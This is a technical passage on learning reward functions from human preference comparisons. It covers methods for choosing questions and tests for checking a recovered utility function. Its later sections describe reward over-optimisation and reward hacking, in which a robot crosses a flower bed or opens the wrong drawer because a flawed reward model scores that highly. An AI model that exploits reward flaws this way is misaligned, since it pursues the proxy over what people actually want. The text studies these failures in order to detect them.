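Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose questions by volume removal, which aims to eliminate as much of the set of possible weights as it can with each answer. For each set of weights, the choice model gives the probability P that the person picks the first option. Let p̄ be the average of P over the weights that are still possible. The score of a question with two options is

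1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)².

If she makes no mistakes, p̄ is the share of the set that favours the first option, and the score is the share that her answer should remove on average. The score is highest, at ½, when p̄ is ½. Sadigh and colleagues applied the method to driving, using an algorithm to construct pairs of manoeuvres the car could physically perform. The method found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new ones.

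Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that comparing two identical trajectories always achieves the maximum volume removal score, even though the answer reveals nothing. Whatever her weights, the person picks each with probability ½, so p̄ is ½. The researchers argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually settles on another question before it finds this one. The method can also choose options that differ but are too similar to tell apart. If a robot arm's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal would have the person compare 4.9 with 5.1.

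Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead. Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. The information gain is

H(p̄) − average of H(P) over the possible weights.

The first term is the designer's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the designer knew the person's weights, because the person might still choose either option. The best questions are therefore ones that the person can answer confidently but the designer can't predict the answer to.

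The table shows both scores for the delivery robot example, assuming that c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical trips | 0.5 | 0 |
| One trip: 3 more parcels for 8 more rough metres | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Ten trips together: 30 more parcels for 80 more rough metres | 0.5 | 0.76 |

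The last two questions both test whether c is above 0.375, but at c = 0.4 the owner answers correctly with probability 0.55 when she compares single trips and 0.88 when she compares ten at once. The advantage of comparing ten trips depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that only the absolute difference in utility matters. If she judges differences as a proportion of the total, ten trips will be no easier to compare than one.

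In four simulated tasks, information gain learned the reward faster than volume removal and produced fewer wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods with 15 people on simulated driving and object-tossing tasks and 12 people on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

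Letting people answer "about equal" helped volume removal in simulation, because a question comparing two identical trajectories no longer gets the highest score. An extended version of the work, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), reports that information gain still learned faster than volume removal with that option.

Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer subtracts a penalty from each question's expected information, to account for things like the person's time, and stops when no remaining question scores above zero. But the rule counts information about the weights whether or not it affects what the robot does. On the original map, a designer who set small penalties would keep asking about c even after B was certain to be the best route. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) observes that volume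 removal and information gain are both designed to reduce uncertainty about the reward function's parameters.

### Asking only when planning stalls

One way to avoid irrelevant questions is to start planning with the rewards unknown and ask only when the next step depends on them. *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013) does this with value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that starts by giving every state a value of zero. In each round, for each state, the algorithm adds every action's immediate reward to the discounted expected value of the next state, and the highest total becomes the state's new value. If the rewards are unknown, it may be impossible to tell which total is highest.

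The interactive version assumes that the designer knows the order of the step grades but not their values. Each total is then a list of how many steps of each grade to expect. To compare two actions, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It picks an action if that action has at least as many steps as the other at or above every grade.
2. Otherwise, it uses a linear program to check whether every reward function in the feasible set favours the same action.
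3. If they disagree, it asks the person which collection of steps she prefers, and adds her answer to the constraints.

For example, if the person prefers three good steps and two bad ones to two good, two fair and one bad, a fair step is worth at most the average of a good step and a bad one. The algorithm can use this bound in every later comparison. Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

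The original algorithm still makes more queries than it needs to, because it compares actions one at a time. If c is between 0.25 and 0.5 and the algorithm processes the robot's routes in the order A, C, B, it makes a query to compare A and C, although B is at least as good as both. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015) avoid this in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* by collecting all the actions and discarding the beaten ones before they ask anything.

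They also rank the remaining questions. One of their scores for a question counts how many other pending questions each possible answer would settle, and uses the smaller count. In the early rounds, when the values are still rough, they let the algorithm discard an action that is probably, but not certainly, worse, and they tighten this test later. Together, these changes greatly reduced the number of questions.

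Interactive value iteration searches for the best action in every state, so it may generate questions about places the robot will hardly ever visit. A designer who cares only about trips from the depot can avoid these questions by considering how often each step occurs.

### Questions that reduce regret

Regan and Boutilier used the minimax-regret policy to decide what to ask. Their questions have the form "Is the reward for this step at least b?" The designer sets b halfway between the known lower and upper bounds on that reward, so either answer halves the interval. People find such numbers hard to judge, so the designer can instead offer a choice between the step for certain and a gamble between the best and worst steps.

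Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for choosing which step to ask about. One always picks the step with the widest interval. The other, the current-solution rule, multiplies the width of each step's interval by how often the step occurs under the minimax-regret policy or the adversary's policy, whichever is more often, and picks the step with the largest product. If neither policy ever takes the robot over a certain bridge, this rule gives a question about the bridge a score of zero.

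They tested the rules with simulated, error-free answers on 20 random decision processes. Each had ten states and five actions, so there were 50 unknown rewards. The current-solution rule reduced minimax regret to zero in under 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. At the end, 67.8 per cent of the initial uncertainty remained, measured by the total length of the intervals. The widest-interval rule left only 15.6 per cent, but it reduced regret more slowly.

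The current-solution rule led to no questions about most steps and as many as eight about a few important ones. Its policies were nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest served to prove that they were. A larger problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 per cent of the combinations.

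A real person might not be able to answer the later questions, because eight halvings leave an interval 1/256 of its original width and she would have to distinguish very similar values. Regan and Boutilier also thought comparing trajectories would be more natural, but that a full trajectory might contain irrelevant detail. They suggested showing counts of the events that matter, as the robot's table of parcels and rough metres does.

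Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, apply a similar idea when the designer has a fixed set of recordings and can only choose which two to show. They fit several reward functions to different random samples of the answers and train a value function Vᵢ for each. They then look for the two trajectories that maximise

|(Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂))|.

One method scores each pair of trajectories by how much two value functions disagree about the difference in value between the trajectories. The argument for this method is that choosing pairs by disagreement about rewards can waste answers on states that don't affect the best policy.

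The method achieved strong results on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks with as few as ten comparisons. Some of this success may be due to another part of the method, which lowers the discount factor where the value estimates disagree most to limit the effect of overestimated future rewards. The method updates the value functions after every answer, so the person may have to wait between questions.

### Cutting the set through its centre

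Sometimes the designer does want the weights themselves, because the robot will work on maps that don't exist yet. Then it makes sense to shrink the whole set of feasible weights. Shi and Knox do this with cutting-plane methods from convex optimisation. Their algorithm finds a point near the centre of the set and asks the person to compare two trajectories that would be equally good if that point were the true weights. Either answer removes a large part of the set.

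They consider two definitions of the centre. The analytic centre minimises the sum of −log(distance) over all the boundaries, which keeps it away from every edge. The volumetric centre takes more account of the set's volume and should remove more per question. With n weights, the number of questions for either method is at most of the order of

n log(nR/ε),

where R is the size of the initial set and ε is the error the designer will accept. For ten weights, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 70, before an unknown constant factor. Making ε ten times smaller adds only about 23.

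In the robot example, the choice of pairs greatly affects how many questions the designer needs. If c could be anywhere from 0 to 1, seven questions that each halve the remaining interval narrow it to a width below 0.01. If the designer picks the tested values of c at random, the interval's average width after m questions is about 2/(m + 1), so reaching 0.01 takes about 200 questions.

This calculation assumes error-free answers, as Shi and Knox do, but halving the range quickly produces questions that people find hard. Suppose the designer starts with a range of 0.25 to 0.5 for c and always asks about trips that differ by 8 rough metres. If c = 0.4, the options differ in utility by 0.2 parcels in the first question and 0.0125 in the fifth. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the owner would get all five right only about 4 per cent of the time.

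The designer can enlarge the differences, since Shi and Knox's trajectories are hypothetical and can be of any size. But the fifth question would need about 1,280 rough metres for its options to differ by 2 parcels, the difference that made the ten-trip question fairly easy. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and moving the examples closer to familiar situations. They report no experiments, so it is not yet known how well people can answer such questions.

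If the robot will only ever choose between the two options in a question, a wrong answer to a near-tie does little harm. An owner who wrongly picks E over B when they differ by 0.01 parcels loses 0.01 parcels a trip. The loss could be much larger if the designer uses that answer to rule out weights and then plans on a new map.

### Imagined trajectories

EARS (Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) also collects preferences between trajectories that never happened. This is useful when running a half-trained policy would be dangerous or expensive, as in setting lockdown rules or giving insulin. In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, and their conversation produces a small set of features, each with a plausible range. The second stage draws random feature totals from these ranges to create imagined trajectories, selects a pair, collects a preference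 and repeats.

If the answers are error-free, EARS uses linear programs to score each pair by how much the utility functions in the feasible set differ on it. The score is the gap between the largest and smallest possible differences in utility between the two options, or zero if both differences have the same sign. With c between 0.25 and 0.5 and the parcel weight fixed at 1, the pair A and C scores 1.5, E and B scores 0.75, and B and C scores zero because every utility function in the set ranks them the same way.

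The score measures how strongly the remaining functions disagree, not how evenly the question splits them. In the ten-trip question, which offers 30 more parcels for 80 more rough metres, the difference runs from −10 to 10, so the score is 20. If the question offered only 21 more parcels for the same 80 metres, the difference would run from −19 to 1, and the score would still be 20. The first question halves the interval, but the second will probably remove only 5 per cent of it.

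Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on lockdown rules, insulin doses and highway traffic, with two different true rewards for each. They scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no relation. In the most practical version, a language model answered the comparison questions after reading the kind of description of the goals that a careful person might write. They compared this with direct prompting, in which a language model reads the same description and writes the reward function itself.

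EARS did better than direct prompting on most tasks. When the goal was to minimise health risks from diabetes, EARS scored 0.85 and direct prompting scored 0.27. When the goal gave more weight to the cost of treatment, the scores were 0.89 and 0.79. But on the traffic task that balanced speed against safe distances, EARS scored about zero and direct prompting scored 0.27. Even with a description written from the true reward function, EARS scored only 0.20 on that task and direct prompting scored 0.17.

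With simulated answers from the true reward function, EARS needed no more comparisons than methods that learned from real trajectories, and often fewer. But EARS fit only a few weights, while those methods trained neural networks, so the result doesn't show that imagined trajectories are as informative as real ones. Performance also depended heavily on the features. When the researchers skipped the first stage and used the raw measurements from the environment, the scores on the two insulin tasks fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. They explain that the selection rule favored questions about irrelevant measurements because the remaining functions disagreed strongly about them.

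No person answered any of these questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about trajectories that may be physically impossible, such as a pandemic with no restrictions and hardly any critical cases. A person may also fill in details that the numbers omit. If the robot's owner reads "30 more parcels", she may picture a heavier robot that blocks the pavement, and so answer a different question from the one the designer asked.

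To make comparisons easier, EARS shows only pairs that differ in at most two features. Mindermann and colleagues explain that when options differ in many ways, some differences favour one option and some the other, which makes the overall judgement hard. Questions limited to two features can still determine all the weights up to scale, because with a linear utility each question concerns the ratio of two weights, and enough ratios determine the rest. Nobody has tested whether two features is the right limit for people.

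### Choosing pairs from many responses

Language model developers usually collect comparisons in bulk, so they choose a rule for making pairs rather than choosing each question individually. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with either the worst response or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger N has two opposing effects on the number of pairs needed to train a reward model.

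The helpful effect is a wider margin, the difference in learned reward between two responses. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. If the developer draws the rejected response independently, the margin between y and y′ is approximately

N × ln(F(y) / F(y′)).

The margin between responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles is 0.8 when N is 2 and 6.5 when N is 16. A wide margin makes errors in fitting less likely to reverse the order. The drawback of a larger N is that nearly every pair includes one of the very best responses, so the data contain few comparisons between middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues measure this by the data's connectivity, which can shrink exponentially as N grows.

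In a synthetic test, larger values of N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. With at least 8,192 pairs, N = 2 did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. With real prompts and responses from a model with 8 billion parameters, larger N also helped when there were few pairs, but with more pairs smaller N only matched it. With N = 16, it took 2,048 pairs to match 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but those 2,048 pairs required twice as many responses.

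Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when human labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap. They argue that a tournament can find the best of N responses in about log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs at N = 16 would require 30,720 judgements, compared with 8,192 at N = 2. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick out the best response at a glance, as they might with images.

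Developers can also change which responses enter the pool. The margin between two responses widens when more of the pool falls between them in quality. This suggests including many mediocre responses when a reward model has to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

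The margins in this design reflect how the developer built the pairs, not how strongly anyone prefers one response to another. With an error-free judge, best-of-N data about the robot's three routes could therefore at best narrow c to between 1/3 and 0.5, the same range a plain ranking gives.

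## Checking a recovered utility function

A utility function can fit every answer the robot's owner has given and still lead the robot to choose a route she dislikes. Before relying on the function, the designer should test it on something the fitting did not already guarantee. Tests range from a simple count of correct predictions to a trial in a new environment, and a function can pass the simple ones and fail the rest.

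### Accuracy on held-out preferences

The designer sets some answers aside, fits the function to the others, and measures its ranking accuracy, which is the share of the set-aside answers where it gives the higher utility to the option the owner preferred. Ranking accuracy needs a benchmark because even the true function can't predict the owner's mistakes. If she follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and c = 0.4, her own utility function predicts only about 60 per cent of her answers about the three routes. The designer can estimate the benchmark by asking some questions twice. An owner who errs on a tenth of her answers, whatever the pair, will contradict herself on 18 per cent of the repeats (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and no function can be expected to predict more than 90 per cent of her answers.

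For language models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its test pairs strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. When developers train a policy on the reward model, the result also depends on whether the two come from the same model family. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy can mislead because it counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. They proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that an error about an output the starting policy rarely produces has little effect on training. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even help, because otherwise the policy may get stuck producing it. When they weighted errors by likely harm, accuracy usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but sometimes still weakly.

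### Rank agreement over trajectories

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the function's:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect match.

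The owner ranks the routes B, C, A. With an estimate of c = 0.3, the function ranks them B, A, C, so it gets two pairs right and one wrong, and the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. With c = 1/3, it ties A and C, and the coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82.

The coefficient requires only the person's preferences, so a designer can use it without knowing the true reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were very small, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 points.

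A high coefficient means little if it comes from only a few answers. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient did not predict which racing agents people would prefer until the set of preferences reached a certain size.

A recovered utility function can also match a person's ranking of single trajectories perfectly and still be seriously wrong about risk. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If the car crashes on one drive in ten, driving has an expected return of 4, so the car should drive. If a crash is really worth −100, the ranking of the three outcomes is the same, but driving has an expected return of −1, so the car should stay parked. The coefficient can detect this mistake only if the person also ranks gambles.

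### Distances between reward functions

In simulations, where the true reward is known, researchers can measure the estimate's distance from it. The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards is a poor measure because it can be large even when both lists give the same ranking of policies, as happens when every reward is multiplied by 100. It can also be small when the rankings are opposite, if all the rewards are tiny.

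Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a distance called STARC:

1. Take all the functions that differ from the estimate only by potential shaping or redistribution, which don't affect the ranking of policies, and pick the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
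3. Do the same for the true reward, and halve the distance between the two results.

A STARC distance of 0 means that the two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 is the largest possible distance. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed an older measure, EPIC, in 2021. EPIC removes shaping by averaging over a fixed distribution of states and actions, then compares the results by their correlation. It doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it can't remove redistribution.

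When each of the delivery robot's three routes is treated as a single action, the calculation simplifies to subtracting their average utility and rescaling. The table compares four estimates with the true value of 0.4. Regret here is what the owner loses per trip when the robot acts on an estimate.

| Estimate of c | Rank agreement | STARC distance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
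| 1/3 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.2 |

The last two estimates have the same rank agreement, but only c = 0.6 leads the robot to pick the wrong route. That estimate is still closer to the truth under STARC, because STARC accounts for choices the robot doesn't currently face. If route B closes, a robot using c = 0.3 will take A and lose 0.4, while a robot using c = 0.6 will correctly take C.

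### What a stronger optimiser finds

The most direct test is to train a policy on the estimate and measure how much less true utility it achieves than the best policy. A designer who doesn't know the true utility can ask the person to compare the trained policy's behaviour with the best known alternatives. This takes a lot of work, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that designers who repeatedly adjust a reward this way can end up tailoring it to one training algorithm. But it can reveal errors that no test on the old trajectories would show.

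Suppose the designer has estimated c as exactly 0.4. The function then ranks A, B and C correctly. A better route planner finds route F, which delivers four parcels over two rough metres by driving through a neighbour's flower bed. The function gives F a utility of 3.2, but the owner would subtract 5 for the flower bed, so F is worth −1.8 to her. The function omits this penalty because none of the routes she judged crossed a flower bed.

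The damage depends on how strongly the robot optimises the fitted utility. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies each route's starting probability by exp(k × fitted utility), where k grows as the penalty weakens. In the table, the robot starts by taking F on one trip in 1,000 and splits the rest equally among the other routes.

| k | Share of trips on F | Average fitted utility | Average true utility |
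|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 7.7% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 85% | 2.89 | −1.37 |

Both averages rise at first, but then the true utility collapses while the fitted utility keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same rise and fall in 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes their curve as growing with the square root of the distance from the starting policy before it declines. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a faulty reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour.

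### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured a failure that did not show up in either accuracy or the trained policy's success rate. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer and trained it on scores from Robometer, a reward model that rates camera images against an instruction. Robometer scored a random success by the untrained policy above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54 per cent, barely better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures involved little movement and were easy to recognise.

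The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

| Training signal | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, corrected | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer looked good by success rate alone, but on a physical arm the share of wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent.

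Opening the wrong drawer could become more common just by outscoring the behaviour it replaced, which was mostly failures with little movement, even if it didn't outscore success. This suggests sorting the starting policy's attempts by outcome before training, to see which kinds of failure score above the attempts they could replace. In a block-stacking task, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong stacks after training. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. To correct the scores, they redrew the images with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, then scored them again.

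### A change in the dynamics

A function can also pass every test in one environment and fail in another. For example, the optimal advantages score route B at 0, C at −0.2 and A at −0.6. On the original map, the rank agreement is 1, the STARC distance is 0 and the owner loses no utility. But once the council has repaved four of A's rough metres, A is worth 2.2 to her, and a robot that still follows these scores takes B, which gives her 1.0 less utility per trip than A would. To detect this, the designer has to change the environment, retrain the policy there and ask her about the result.

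### Finding the fault

When a function fails, the pattern of errors often suggests why.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Wrong choice model | Accuracy reaches the benchmark, but the predicted probabilities don't match how often the person gives each answer |
| Missing feature | She repeats the same "wrong" answers, and they involve something the function doesn't measure |
| Several people pooled as one | Each person is consistent, but they disagree with one another, and separate fits predict better |
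| Biased comparison pairs | Accuracy is high on held-out pairs from the old source and drops on pairs from the trained policy |
| Wrong model of the dynamics | The error stops falling as answers accumulate, then changes when the designer improves the estimate of the hidden state |

Pooling can be hard to notice because the pooled estimate may look sensible. Suppose two people share the robot, one with c = 0.2 and the other with c = 0.6, and each answers half the questions under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. Fitting one function to their combined answers comparing A with B and B with C gives c = 0.39, which describes neither person. The robot takes route B, although one person likes A best and the other C. B is a reasonable compromise here because each person loses only 0.2.

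A wrong model of the dynamics matters when the robot has to infer the state because it can't observe it. Suppose the robot detects rough ground from wheel vibration and overestimates the length of every rough stretch by a quarter. It records 7.5 rough metres on A and 2.5 on B. Even if the designer knows exactly how often the owner gives each answer, the equations become 5m − p = 0.6 and p − 2.5m = 0.2, which give c = 0.32 instead of 0.4. More answers only make the designer more confident in 0.32. If the designer then plans with an accurate map, the robot will choose route E over B, and the owner will lose 0.2 per trip.

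Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse this problem for linear rewards and Bradley–Terry answers. The robot's belief is a probability for each possible hidden state, which it updates after every observation using a learned model of the environment. Errors in that model distort the beliefs, and so the features that the designer uses to fit the reward. Their bound on the error in the weights has three parts:

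- a sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons;
- an error from the distorted beliefs;
- a bias from a term that keeps the calculation stable.

More comparisons reduce only the sampling error. With the recommended settings, the other two parts of the error shrink roughly with the square root of the average belief error, so at some point it is better to spend money on sensors or a better model than on more comparisons. In simulations with 10 to 50,000 comparisons, more comparisons reduced the error, and larger belief errors generally increased it. These simulations added errors directly to the features, so they tested the last stage of the analysis rather than a complete robot.

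### How much a wrong assumption can matter

Every choice model is wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward. They find that it mostly does not when the reward is inferred from an observed policy.

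In this analysis, a model is robust if the inferred reward is always within a chosen STARC distance of the true one. The standard softmax model is completely robust to a wrong value of β, which changes only the scale of the inferred reward. But if the designer assumes slightly wrong transition probabilities or a slightly wrong discount factor, the STARC distance can reach at least 0.5, which means the two rewards are nearly unrelated. Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful.

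Potential shaping explains the result for discounting, because demonstrations can't reveal the shaping, however large the shaping function h is. If the designer assumes γ = 0.99 but the true value is 0.98, shaping that looks harmless to the designer leaves an extra reward of 0.01 × h(next state). If h = 100 in some state, the agent gets an extra reward of 1 each time it arrives there.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards. A designer who allows only rewards built from a few features may exclude the troublesome rewards, though the true reward must still be among those that remain. The theorems also concern policies, not comparisons. Noisy comparisons of fragments by partial return can reveal shaping, so the argument about discounting doesn't apply to them. It should apply if people judge by regret, which shaping doesn't change.

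Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Learning the model of behaviour from the same data does not easily avoid these errors. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an algorithm that looks for the simplest combination of reward and behaviour model always has degenerate solutions available.

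### When to stop

A practical stopping rule needs two conditions, because each covers a weakness in the other. The designer can stop asking questions when:

1. the policy's worst-case regret over the feasible set is at most δ, the loss the owner will accept, on every map where the robot will work;
2. the function's error rate e on n fresh answers satisfies e + √(ln(1/α) / 2n) ≤ e_max.

Here α is the accepted chance of a falsely good test result, and e_max should be somewhat above the person's own error rate. The square-root term is the same margin for luck as in the guarantee for slack variables. It is valid here because the designer fixes the function before collecting the fresh answers. Some of the fresh questions should be about the trained policy's behaviour.

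A recovered utility function should have both low regret and a low error rate. Regret can be low even when the model is wrong, because a wrong model can shrink the feasible set around the wrong value. A function with a low error rate may predict most answers well and still leave the best route undecided. If only the regret is too high, the designer should ask more questions. If the error rate is well above e_max, the designer should first look for a fault in the model, because more answers would only make a wrong estimate look more certain. If the error rate is acceptable but the margin is too wide, the designer should collect more fresh answers for the test.

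On the original map, the owner's first two answers bring the worst-case regret to zero. The designer then asks her to compare B with route F, which the planner now ranks highest. The function with c = 0.4 scores F 2 points above B, so under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 she should pick B only 12 per cent of the time. She picks B on three separate days, which would have a probability of less than 0.2 per cent if the function were right. The designer asks why, learns about the flower bed, and adds a penalty f for crossing one. Her preference for B now means that 2 − 2c > 4 − 2c − f, so f is above 2, and B is at least as good as every other route for all remaining pairs of c and f. The worst-case regret is zero again, but the designer needs new answers for the second condition, because she used the old ones in choosing the features.
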